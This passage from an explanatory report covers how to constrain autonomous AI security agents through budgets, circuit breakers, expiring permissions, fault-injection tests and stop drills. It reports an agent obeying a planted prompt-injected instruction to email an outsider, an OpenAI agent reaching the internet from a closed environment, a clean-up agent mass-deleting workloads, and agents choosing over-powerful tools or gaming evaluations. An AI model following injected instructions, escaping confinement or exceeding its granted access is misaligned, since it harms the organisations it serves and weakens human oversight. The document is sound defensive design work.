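The admission policy would also stop an agent that had stolen a credential and bypassed the gateway, which the gateway's own rules can't do.

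However, the printed admission policy applies only to identities in the agents' namespace, while the tool servers, which send the requests, run in another. As printed, it would not cover the request in step 5. Podala Narasimha says elsewhere in the paper that the rules should match the tool servers too, so the omission is only in the example. But a team that copied the example would have only one of the two checks it expected.

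The admission policy also accepts a request that doesn't specify the number of copies. Some software leaves out a value of zero, so a request for zero copies might pass. An empty value caused the Google and Cloudflare failures described earlier, so a team should test the rule with a real request for zero copies.

Neither policy forbids cutting a busy service from 40 copies to 1 either, which would do almost as much harm as stopping it. The only safeguard is the engineer's approval. A limit on the size of the change, such as removing at most half of the copies in any hour, would cover both cases.

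A security agent might have a good reason to ask for zero copies, because stopping a compromised service cuts off the attacker who is using it. Under the ban, the agent needs another response, such as isolating the affected copies from the network while they keep running, which also leaves them intact for analysts to examine.

### Autonomy by environment and kind of action

Organisations usually try out changes in a development environment and then in staging, a rehearsal copy of the real system, before they reach production. Podala Narasimha gives the agent less freedom at each stage:

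| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and measurements | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change for review | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with notice to staff | After approval |
| Delete something | After approval | After approval | Never |

An approval covers one exact call and expires, so an agent with approval to run four copies can't use it to request two. The gateway also shows the engineer what the change would do before it happens.

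The printed gateway policy is stricter than this table. It has no rule that permits a restart in development, so it denies one by default. This mistake is safe, but developers would soon ask for an exception.

In the table, a person approves every change in production, so no security action there is autonomous as this text defines the term. SecODD, by contrast, lets software carry out reversible actions on its own within a declared domain. A security team could add a row that allows automatic reversible containment in production as long as the change budget is not used up.

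### Circuit breakers

Each agent in the design has budgets for tool calls, changes in a given period, and spending, as well as circuit breakers that cut it off when it shows signs of failing. Podala Narasimha's breaker opens after repeated failed repairs of the same object, repeated refusals by the policy engine, or a change that hasn't improved the problem that prompted it. A person then takes over. The paper gives no figures for any of these budgets or triggers.

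Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent may make up to 20 changes an hour, and its circuit breaker opens after two restarts that each fail to halve a service's error rate within five minutes. An expired certificate is causing errors on 8 percent of requests, and a restart can't fix it. The agent restarts the service at 10:00 and 10:05, and the breaker opens at 10:10. Without the breaker, the agent could restart the service every five minutes all day, because 12 changes an hour is under the limit of 20.

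This test of improvement works less well in security. An isolated laptop stops contacting suspicious servers whether or not it was infected, so the isolation seems to have worked either way. If the attacker moves to another machine, a correct isolation can look like a failure. Refused requests are a better trigger for suspension. An agent that asks five times in ten minutes for actions outside its scope is probably misconfigured, or somebody has misled it. Refusals caused by an empty budget shouldn't count, since an agent that is working properly would get many of those in a real outbreak.

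A breaker reacts after harm has happened, whereas a budget blocks the action beforehand. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) compares the two in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. A price alert prompts all 50 agents to buy at once.

| Control | Average unrecoverable exposure, relative to the tolerance |
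|---|---|
| Limits on each agent only | 2.4 times |
| Breaker, with losses reported 50 time steps late | 2.2 times |
| Breaker, with losses reported at once | 1.03 times |
| Shared budget, charged before each order | 0.48 times |

The late breaker hardly helped because the rush to buy lasted only 50 steps. A security team that learns a day later that isolations were wrong has the same problem, so it needs the change budget first and the breaker in addition.

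### How authority grows while the model stays the same

All these checks enforce somebody's decision about what the agent may do. That decision can go out of date even if nobody touches the model. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, call this authority drift, and it can happen in several ways:

- **A new tool.** Someone connects the security agent to the email system so that it can remove phishing messages.
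- **A broader credential.** An engineer replaces a credential for one office's accounts with one for every office.
- **Lasting memory.** The agent starts keeping notes between alerts, and a wrong note that a server is only for testing affects its decisions for months.
- **A dropped approval.** During a busy week, the team stops requiring a signature before the agent disables an administrator's account, and nobody restores the rule.

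*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar name for a different problem, in which an agent exceeds its limits through steps that each look reasonable. The enforcement point has to catch those violations. With authority drift, people widen the agent's limits and the agent stays within them, so every check passes.

Excess permissions were common long before AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study of 447,000 automated jobs on GitHub, of which 99.8 percent had more permissions than they needed. This is largely because adding a permission gets today's work done, while removing one may break something, and nobody complains about an unused permission. Research on agents has the same bias. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found many mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost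 none for revoking them or letting them expire.

As a remedy, Dutta and Moharir propose a file that lists an agent's tools, credentials, memory, approvals and logs, much as a software bill of materials lists a program's components. Software can compare two versions of the file and report what changed. The researchers wrote such files for 13 open-source agents and made up to three random changes to each, such as adding a tool or switching off a log. The comparison found all 33 changes and classified each correctly.

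The perfect score is limited evidence, because the changes were edits to the same fields that the software compares. It shows that the file has a place to record these kinds of drift, but not that anyone would record a new permission there. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations. If an administrator widens a credential in the login system and forgets to update the file, the software can't detect the change. Dutta and Moharir also report no test with harmless changes, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

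### Three harmless grants

A list of changes also doesn't show what the permissions can do together. Suppose the example organisation has 8,000 accounts and gives its security agent three new permissions over six months. The permissions involve a group called "Under investigation", whose members must give extra proof of identity when they log in.

| Month | New permission | Reason | Effect on its own |
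|---|---|---|---|
| January | Add an account to the group | To check a suspicious login | One employee has an extra login step |
| March | Add a whole group of accounts at once | To cover a contractor's team of 30 | More people have the extra step |
| June | Change the login rule for the group | To block its members' logins from abroad | A stricter rule for the few people in the group |

In July the agent can add the group "All staff" to "Under investigation" and change the rule to block every login. These two requests would lock out all 8,000 users. Neither request technically disables an account, so neither counts toward the agent's cap of 20 accounts an hour.

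*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this capability creep and notes that systems that check each call separately can't detect it. Counting every affected account would prevent the earlier mass lockout and this one too, but somebody has to tell the enforcement point which accounts each new operation affects. Mohammadi's design counts unclassified operations against the budget at the highest rate that could apply, which is a good default.

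The simplest defence is to compare actual permissions with approved ones every day, as described earlier. The comparison software should read the actual permissions from the login system, the gateway and the detection console rather than from a file that describes them. It should also run whenever one of those systems logs a change. If it finds an extra permission to change something, it puts the agent in advisory mode and calls the owner. An extra permission to read can be handled through a ticket. One extra permission to make changes is enough for suspension because, although someone may have just forgotten to remove it, an intruder with an administrator's account could have added it.

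The comparison has to use the approved list, because a comparison with the previous day's list would never show the agent in the example gaining more than one harmless permission. Whoever reviews a request for a new permission should likewise see every permission the agent already holds.

Even then, people can't review every combination. Nine permissions have 84 possible combinations of three, and 30 have 4,060. Parkinson and colleagues propose that software check each request against a list of combinations that no agent may hold. A rule that no agent may both choose who belongs to a group and change what happens to its members would have blocked the June request. Their check also counts permissions that the agent has given up during a session, because what it read with them is still in its context. Such a list covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of, so the comparison with the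 approved permissions is still necessary.

### Permissions that expire with the task

A permission that expires can't build up. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the timing of permissions matters by counting the unneeded permissions an agent holds at each step and adding up the counts. For example, a task might have three steps: read a file, change a setting and send a message. An agent that gets all three permissions at the start holds two unneeded ones at every step, for a total of 6. If it gets each permission when needed and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.

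They applied this count to 12 workflows of four to seven steps:

| When the agent gets and loses permissions | Unneeded permissions, average total | Of these, kept after their last use |
|---|---|---|
| Gets everything available, keeps it | 117.3 | 13 |
| Gets what the task needs at the start, keeps it | 26 | 13 |
| Gets each permission when first needed, keeps it | 13 | 13 |
| Gets each permission for one step only | 0 | 0 |

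The first three rows have the same value in the last column. Granting permissions late or narrowly reduces the total, but only expiry removes permissions the agent has finished using.

In a separate test, a small language model handled an email task that included a planted instruction to send a second message to an outsider. The agent tried to follow it in every run. The message went out in all nine runs in which the agent kept its permission to send, and in none of the three in which the permission had expired. The agent completed its proper task in every run. The test covered one workflow with one model, and the repeated runs were identical, so it shows that expiry can work but not how often. Yu and colleagues also gave the software perfect knowledge of what each step required, which a real system wouldn't have.

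One practical approach is to issue a permission for a single action. AAIF's *How to build reliable AI agent systems for production* gives the example of permission to update the shipping address on one account once. Similarly, the enforcement point could permit the security agent to isolate one named laptop within the next five minutes. Because the agent runs all the time, its "task" has to mean handling one alert. The agent's permission to release the laptop should last until the laptop is back on the network. Otherwise, the permission could expire before the agent can undo a mistaken isolation.

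Narrowing an agent's permissions can be automatic, but a person should approve any widening, and the agent must have no way to widen them indirectly. Podala Narasimha warns that an agent with write access to its own namespace might widen its cloud permissions by editing a label on its identity. The platform team should therefore own the link between the agent's identity and its cloud permissions.

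### An end date for every level of autonomy

Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist, published the Security Autonomy Matrix in August 2026 and summarised it for SANS. The table has one row for each security workflow in which an AI agent can make damaging mistakes. Each row lists an accountable person and a separate level of autonomy for each kind of action: reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. The levels run from manual, where a person does everything, through advisory, supervised and conditional to independent. A supervised agent acts only after a person approves. A conditional agent, like the one in the example, acts alone within set limits.

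Every level has an end date, and any level above supervised falls back to supervised if nobody renews it in time. This reverses the usual incentive, because an agent keeps its autonomy only if somebody renews it. However, a missed renewal could leave an agent waiting for approval during a weekend attack, so end dates should fall on ordinary working mornings, with a reminder some weeks before.

A significant change to the model reopens the decision early, because the agent earned its autonomy under the old model. So does a set number of undone actions, for example if people had to restore two legitimate emails that the agent removed in a quarter.

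That number is too low for the example agent, which would reach it in over 99 percent of quarters even with an error rate of 1 percent. The count should also include only releases of machines that were healthy when the agent isolated them, because staff release every infected laptop too once they have cleaned it.

The matrix is a form for recording decisions, and nobody has yet published evidence that organisations using it have fewer accidents. It does provide a baseline for comparing permissions, with a name and a date attached.

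### Budgets sized by what can be undone

A permission normally either allows an action or forbids it. In *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Malhotra (2026) argues that this is the wrong form of permission for an agent. (A token is a credential that grants access.) At Anthropic, the AI company where Malhotra works, a clean-up agent was supposed to delete unused workloads from a cluster. One stage of its command produced no output, so the filter was lost and the command matched every workload. The agent deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds, affecting roughly 20 engineers. It was using Malhotra's own credentials, which permitted everything it did.

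Removing the agent's permission to delete would have prevented this, but a person would then have had to make the legitimate deletions the agent would eventually have needed to make. Malhotra instead proposes a budget that refills. A neighbouring team capped hourly deletions for each kind of resource in each namespace and enforced the limit on the cluster. Staff can override the limit in exceptional cases, but the override does not work in an agent's session.

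According to Malhotra, a rate limit would have stopped the clean-up agent after a few tens of workloads. That depends on whether the limit applies per namespace or overall. If each of the 20 engineers had ten workloads in a separate namespace, a cap of 15 per namespace would never have taken effect, and the agent would still have removed all 200. The agent therefore also needs a cap across all namespaces.

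The agent also can't be allowed to choose the name the software uses to count its actions, or it could get a fresh budget by changing that name. At Anthropic, a proxy outside the agent stamps every request with an identity, which any jobs the agent starts inherit. Written instructions are useful for explaining why an action is risky, but Malhotra reports that one such instruction works only about 80 percent of the time.

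He decides how large a budget should be by asking whether the agent can restore the previous state by itself and how bad a mistake would be. If the agent can undo the action and the harm is tolerable, it may go ahead within its limit. Otherwise a second person has to agree. He also considers whether anyone would notice a mistake. An agent may re-enable a skipped software test, because the test fails visibly if the decision was wrong, but it may not skip a test, because that could hide a fault.

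If a security agent wrongly isolates a laptop, the owner will soon call, but nobody will complain if the agent wrongly closes an alert or releases a laptop that is still infected. The agent may therefore isolate laptops within its budget, but the earlier rule requiring evidence of a mistake before it releases a machine should also apply to closing alerts.

Mohammadi charges each action to the budget according to the loss that would remain after every attempt to recover it. In the purchasing simulation, the company recovers 75 percent of an order's value on average, but sometimes much less. Each order therefore uses budget equal to 52 percent of its value, which covers the loss in 95 percent of cases. A $20,000 order uses $10,400 of the $250,000 budget. With a mix of refundable and final orders, the agents placed orders worth 1.8 times as much under this method as under a cap on total value.

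However, the prices have to be right. When Mohammadi halved them, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32 percent of runs. Even correct prices failed if the event that made all the agents buy also made orders harder to cancel. When average recovery fell from 75 to 25 percent, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59 percent of runs.

Isolated laptops have the same problem. Suppose the help desk can release one laptop every six minutes. A single wrong isolation costs its owner six minutes, so 40 of them seem to cost four hours in total. But the owners have to queue, and the last one waits four hours alone. Together they lose

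6 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 4,920 minutes, or 82 hours.

That is about 20 times the estimate. Undoing an action 40 times may be hard even if undoing it once is easy, so each isolation should use more of the change budget as the number of machines already waiting grows.

Parkinson and colleagues would also penalize an agent for holding permissions it isn't using, and show it the penalty, so that it has a reason to give them up. They suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, with an added penalty as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of permissions. They cite a test in which 6 of 11 language-model agents picked a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30 percent of cases. They don't evaluate their proposal, so it isn't known whether showing agents the penalty would change this behavior.

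### Do tight permissions bring back constant approvals?

Every restriction described so far can turn into a request for approval, and too many requests lead to oversight fatigue. Parkinson and colleagues cite one supplier's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission requests.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the requests were probably fine. If 20 out of 1,000 requests are harmful and users refuse 70, those 70 may include all 20 harmful ones or none. An organisation can test this by planting a few harmful requests and counting how many its staff refuse.

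Still, the objection is sound for yes-or-no permissions. An agent that takes 60 actions a week and needs approval for each one would ask about 3,100 times a year. A budget avoids most of these requests, since the agent asks only when it reaches a limit or an action falls outside its scope. Making more actions reversible helps too. Zeltser suggests moving suspected phishing messages to a quarantine instead of deleting them, so that an administrator can restore any removed by mistake and the agent can handle routine removals alone.

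The remaining approvals are for the limits themselves. A team with 12 workflows, each renewed every six months, has 24 renewals a year. That is few enough to read properly, though a busy manager could still rush through them. It would help if the renewal form listed the permissions the agent had used since the last renewal and dropped the others unless somebody ticked them. Emergency permissions, such as the reserve of five isolations, would go unused in most half-years, so the accountable person would have to tick those to keep them.

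## Setting limits by replay and testing them by injected faults

The example agent's cap of 40 isolations in any 60 minutes is invented. A real organisation can choose its cap by replaying past incidents. For each incident, it works out from the records how many machines the agent would have had to isolate and what effect different caps would have had.

### Choosing a cap from past incidents

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an organisation has records of 40 attacks. In 38 of them, isolating at most 10 machines within an hour would have been enough. One attack needed 25 isolations and one needed 60.

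| Cap per hour | Attacks left partly uncontained | Infected machines left to staff | Healthy machines lost in one bad run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 40 | 65 | 10 |
| 25 | 1 of 40 | 35 | 25 |
| 60 | None | 0 | 60 |

With its cap of 40, the example agent would fully contain no more of these attacks than with a cap of 25. In the largest attack, the higher cap would leave 20 machines for staff to handle instead of 35, but every bad run could affect 15 more healthy machines.

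A separately approved increase in the cap is a better way to handle rare large attacks than a cap that is always high. The table seems to favour a cap of 60 if an infected machine does far more harm than a healthy one that is offline for an hour, but it only compares caps that stay fixed during an attack. Suppose instead that the agent has a cap of 10 and calls a person when it reaches it. The person looks at the ten isolated machines and, if the attack is real, approves 50 more isolations. If that takes ten minutes, the low cap adds a ten-minute wait in two attacks out of 40. A bad run stops at ten machines as long as the person notices that they are healthy. An organisation with nobody on call at night can't rely on these approvals, and may prefer a cap of 25 for those hours.

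Forty attacks are also too few to show how common large attacks are or how large they can get. Two of the 40 needed more than 10 isolations, so the true share that does could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 percent. If the next attack comes from the same distribution, it has a 1 in 41 chance of being larger than all 40, so even 60 isolations isn't a safe maximum.

The replay has to follow the time stamps, because a total doesn't show how many machines were isolated in each hour. An attack that spread to 25 machines over three hours, but to no more than 9 in any hour, fits under an hourly cap of 10. Old records also reflect how slowly people responded. If staff needed two hours to notice the attack that reached 60 machines, a fast agent might have had to isolate only the first eight. The count may also include healthy machines that staff isolated as a precaution, and it leaves out attacks that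 nobody noticed.

### Shadow mode

Shadow mode adds current data, because the agent works on live alerts without its proposals taking effect. If the enforcement point still runs its normal checks and tracks a simulated budget, a month in shadow mode shows how often the agent would have reached each cap, how often the inventory was too old, and which proposals the analysts thought were wrong.

Shadow mode can't show what happens after an action. A laptop that the agent would have isolated stays connected and keeps raising alerts, so the agent may propose the same isolation ten times and seem to use up its whole budget on one machine. If an analyst isolates the laptop, the agent's next proposals depend on what the analyst did. Shadow mode also can't show whether the agent's commands would work, whether the laptop would come back online afterwards, or how an attacker would react.

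A test network fills part of this gap. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), software carried out the chosen responses during two-hour episodes and removed any disabled machine from the agent's view of the network, so each action changed the information the agent used to choose the next one. Vallabhaneni and colleagues' system first tries each containment in a simulated copy of the live network, to catch mistakes such as isolating the only working DNS server. The copy can only predict failures that involve something it contains. If the invoicing program runs on somebody's desktop and nobody has recorded this, the simulation won't show that isolating the desktop would stop invoicing.

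*AgentSOC* (2026) describes a security agent whose actions start as dry runs and take effect only when their conditions are met. Dry runs are useful, but they don't test what happens after a lost reply or a crash halfway through a real command, so those failures need separate tests.

### Tests of a self-adjusting training system

Ma and Wu (2026), in *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops*, directly tested the enforcement of limits, though in self-adjusting software, not security response. A controller manages agents that train a simulated robot to fold shirts, and it may change how the training works between rounds. The controller could appear to improve by making the test easier or using more computing time than it should.

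A human-set policy therefore fixes the goal, the target score, the computing budget, the maximum number of rounds, the permitted tasks, the test set and the conditions for release. It also fixes the random seed, the kind of model and the owner. Before every stage, the software checks the policy and the test set against stored hashes to detect any changes to the files. The controller may pick at most two changes per round from a fixed catalogue. It supplies only the name of each change, and trusted code sets the numbers within fixed ranges. Similarly, a security agent could name an action and a machine, and the enforcement point would determine how many budget units the action uses.

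The budget counts hours of work on graphics processors (GPUs). At every entry in the log, the hours already settled plus the hours of unfinished work must not exceed the budget. After a crash, the operator may restart the run with different equipment, so the software works out again how many training steps it can afford:

steps = (budget − hours already charged − hours reserved for the final test) / hours per step, rounded down.

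In one of the restarts that Ma and Wu tested, the budget is 20 GPU-hours, and the run crashes after one step, which used 1 GPU-hour. The final test needs 0.2. The operator restarts on twice as many processors with steps twice as long, so each step now uses 4 GPU-hours. The remaining budget covers (20 − 1 − 0.2) / 4 = 4.7 steps, so the software can run 4 more. If it had saved only the number of steps left at the old rate, which was 18, those steps would have used 72 GPU-hours.

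| Fault | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crash at one of 24 points in the run | 240 | All reached the same outcome as an uninterrupted run, but 30 repeated a call to the planner |
| Restart with different processors or step lengths | 40 | All stayed within budget at every log entry |
| Order to stop | 30 | No further training steps charged; work resumed only after an explicit clearance |
| Altered or damaged files | 80 | The software refused to continue after 70 alterations and repaired 10 half-written log entries |
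| Forbidden output from the model | 176 | All passed the specified checks |

Most of the forbidden outputs tried to change one of 19 protected settings, using three styles of capital letters and three depths of nesting.

The 30 repeated calls are the most useful result for security. In each case, the software crashed after the planner returned an answer but before saving it, so it called the planner again after restarting. The repetition did no harm because this planner follows fixed rules and always returns the same answer, but a language model might return a different one. If the repeated call had reset a password, the user would have lost the new password as well as the old one.

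The perfect scores show that the software met its specification at the points Ma and Wu chose, but they don't estimate how often it would fail in use. All 240 crash results came from ten random seeds, one simulator and one fixed planner, and the crash points leave out most disk, operating system and network failures. Anyone who can rewrite the whole log could also recalculate its hashes. The software also records a training step after doing the work, so a power cut could make it repeat work that it never counted against the budget. The example agent's enforcement point avoids that by subtracting the unit before the action.

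The limits did leave room for useful work, which can't be assumed given what happened with Silva's defenders. The robot reached its target score in all 50 runs with the permitted changes between rounds, and never without them. Ma and Wu had set up the simulator so that the robot could reach the target.

### Why the enforcement point must ask the target

The tests in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) were closer to a security agent's work, because the actions changed a separate system by adding alerts, updating tickets and moving cases between states. An action is idempotent if repeating the request has no further effect. Xu's full software gave each action a permanent identifier, which the target system used to recognise repeats. In 200 trials with crashes and repeated deliveries, it produced no duplicates, while three simpler versions each produced 117.

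When Xu switched off only the step in which the restarted software checks with the target whether the action took effect, there were still no duplicates. But in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the software couldn't determine whether it had happened. With that step switched on, it always could. A security agent's enforcement point therefore needs a detection console that recognises repeated requests and can also report whether a given laptop is isolated. Xu built the target as well as the software, and a commercial console may offer only one of these capabilities, or neither.

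Moving a case between states never produced a duplicate, even in the simpler versions, because the request required the case to still be in its old state, so the second attempt failed. This kind of conditional write would have helped AWS.

The full software was about seven times slower than the simplest version. On the slower of two test machines, it still completed 3 actions a second, which is ample for an agent limited to 40 isolations an hour. A bigger drawback is that it does not mark an action as finished without saved evidence. When Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, and someone on a security team would have to resolve each one by hand.

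In Xu's first set of tests, the software was supposed to inject a fault by losing or delaying a reply in 500 trials on each operating system, but nothing recorded whether it did. Xu had to count those trials as unknown and run new ones. The tests in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) avoid this problem by inserting faults at the boundary between the agent and its tools and writing each one to a separate record.

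An injected crash also has to come at the right moment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that killing a program after two seconds tests whatever it happened to be doing. The worst time for the example agent to crash is after the console has isolated a laptop but before the log shows it, which may last only milliseconds. The tester should make the program pause there and then kill it. The test software must also not give the restarted program any hints it wouldn't have in real use.

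### Seven tests for a security agent

The seven tests below apply these methods to the example agent on test machines. The tester reads the results from the detection console and the login system because a fault in the agent could make its own log wrong in the same way.

| Fault | How to cause it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry cut during an action | Block all sensor reports just after the isolation command goes out | The unit stays used and the isolation counts as unconfirmed; the agent has only its reserve; the person on call gets a page |
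| Inventory out of date | Replace the inventory with one from two days ago | The enforcement point refuses the request, subtracts nothing and suspends the agent |
| Duplicate requests | Drop the reply to an isolation so that the agent asks again | One isolation and one unit used |
| Several agents at the last unit | Leave one unit and send three requests at the same instant | One isolation, two refusals and a balance of 0 |
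| Counters lost on restart | Crash the enforcement point after 39 isolations and delete its counters | One unit left, recalculated from the log; none if the log is gone too |
| Permission added during a task | Let the agent change firewall rules while it is handling an alert | The enforcement point refuses any firewall change, puts the agent in advisory mode and calls the owner |
| Suspension halfway through a change | Suspend the agent after the first of three steps | No new step from the agent; the enforcement point brings the change to a state approved in advance |

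The lost counters are easy to overlook because a restart usually seems to fix the problem. If each restart restored the full budget of 40 isolations, an enforcement point that crashed every five minutes would allow 12 × 40 = 480 isolations an hour. When the log is gone, a person can rebuild the count from the console's isolation history.

The test with three simultaneous requests needs to run many times, because a faulty program can pass it by lucky timing. The tests with the old inventory and the added permission each need a companion test in which an ordinary, justified isolation must succeed. Otherwise, an enforcement point that refuses every request could pass both.

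The organisation should repeat the tests after any significant change to the model, its tools or its permissions. Ziv Karliner, whose company sells security for AI agents, recommends this in a column for SC Media. He also recommends giving an agent more autonomy only once there is evidence that it can be shut down and its credentials revoked.

### Leaving a half-finished change safe

An agent is most likely to fail the test of being suspended halfway through a change. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examined six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five can pause for approval before an action, but in all five the pause held back only that action, and another action in the same step could go ahead in the meantime. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs when Khan tested live models on unmodified frameworks with tasks meant to reveal the problem. On more ordinary tasks, the models made their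 changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear. In some frameworks, an action could also take effect after the software had reported it as cancelled.

Khan's remedy is to route every action through a gate outside the framework, much like the enforcement point. Ma and Wu's controller stopped correctly all 30 times, but none of its work was in progress on another company's console at the time.

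Suspending an agent can leave a system in a bad state even when the suspension works perfectly. Suppose the agent is replacing a firewall rule that blocks an attacker's address with a broader one. If it deletes the old rule first and is suspended before it adds the new one, the attacker can get back in. If it adds the new rule first, the worst result is two rules that overlap. Ordering the steps so that stopping after any of them is tolerable avoids this problem.

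Ordering isn't always enough. To contain a stolen account, the agent might disable the account, end its open sessions and isolate the laptop. If it stops after the first step, the attacker can carry on in a session that is already open. The organisation should therefore decide in advance what happens at each stopping point:

- **After the account is disabled,** the enforcement point ends the sessions itself, using a fixed script that doesn't involve the model.
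- **After the sessions have ended,** it leaves the laptop alone and passes the case to an analyst, because isolating it would be a separate decision.
- **If the alert has turned out to be false,** it enables the account again, and the user logs in afresh.

The enforcement point should also reserve units for all three steps before the first one starts, so that the budget can't run out partway through.

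Vallabhaneni and colleagues require their agent to write a script that reverses each proposed action, and they attach the script to the analyst's ticket. This saves time, but a script written for a finished change may fail on a partly finished one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a study by Li, Cai and Lou of incidents in which the recovery did more damage than the original fault, and recommends crashing the recovery procedure on purpose as well. For the example agent, that means running the reversal script from every stopping point and crashing it once at each.

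### How long does it take to stop an agent?

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends regular drills that record how long it takes to contain a problem. Tsipursky describes one in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. An employee asks a test agent for several harmless changes, including an account update that waits in a queue, and withdraws the agent's permission halfway through. Someone then independently checks that the queued changes and any tasks the agent had passed to other agents have stopped, and that the credentials no longer work. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* adds that the drill should test agents working as a team, since testing them one at a time can miss what they do together.

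Neither article reports results, and no organisation seems to have published times from a drill for both stopping a security agent and restoring it. The available times come from real incidents at AI developers and testers, and from one company's description of its own system.

| Case | Time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | Alert after about 12 minutes, acknowledged 3 minutes later; staff stopped the run about 2.5 hours after the alert |
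| UK AI Security Institute, 28 July 2026 | Runs ended and machines isolated within an hour of detection |
| OpenAI's Control Room, November 2026 | At most 35 seconds from the order to stop, according to the company |

In OpenAI's September incident, an agent reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to be closed. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't. The people watching it noticed the alert within minutes, so faster detection would have saved very little time. The institute's figure comes from Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece that also calls for independent records to confirm every stop.

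OpenAI has since built a central stop mechanism, described in its *Control Room*. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the software that runs the models uses each research job's identifier to check whether the job may continue. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software reuses recent answers to cope with the volume of checks. If Control Room itself fails, the models produce no output. OpenAI keeps the check outside the research programs because they change too often to be trusted with it.

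CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results or counts of false alarms. The 35 seconds start only after a person or monitoring system decides to stop the job. After the shutdown, the job's own program may keep running without the model and could still send a command it has already prepared.

At 50 isolations a minute, the faulty agent described earlier would isolate another 29 machines in 35 seconds and, without a cap, 7,500 in two and a half hours. An organisation that has never timed its stop mechanism should set the budget as if nobody will stop the agent for hours.

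### Restoring the agent's authority

Switching an agent back on can itself cause an outage. OpenAI describes one such outage on its status page. A circuit breaker had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computing capacity to models, while other automation kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the pause ended, the queued changes all ran at once and took many of the programs that run the models out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

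A security agent suspended for three hours could likewise return to 60 queued isolations, many for laptops that analysts have already cleaned. This is another reason to cancel queued isolations when a suspension begins. When the agent resumes, it can review the alerts that are still open and make new requests based on current facts. Its earlier actions must still count against the rolling limits, or a suspension would restore its budget.

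The evidence needed to restore authority depends on the reason for withdrawing it:

| Reason for suspension | Evidence needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry was missing | Every group of machines is reporting, a harmless test event from each has arrived, and somebody has explained the gap | The head of security operations |
| The counters were lost | The new count matches the console's history of isolations | The head of security operations |
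| The agent had an extra permission | The permission is gone or approved, and the logs show who added it and whether the agent used it | The agent's owner and the owner of the system concerned |
| The model had changed | The agent has passed all seven tests and a new period in shadow mode | The person who approved the original limits |

The agent's own explanation can help an investigator find the cause, but it isn't evidence that the cause is gone. If an attacker has misled the agent, the explanation may be wrong for the same reason.

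The organisation can restore the agent's authority in stages. After a period in advisory mode, the agent might work for a day with a cap of 10 isolations an hour, which would have been enough for 38 of the 40 past attacks. The organisation should also time the restoration, from the decision to restore the agent until it has correctly isolated and released a test machine. Analysts have to contain attacks by hand during that time, so its length determines how many hours of cover the organisation needs.
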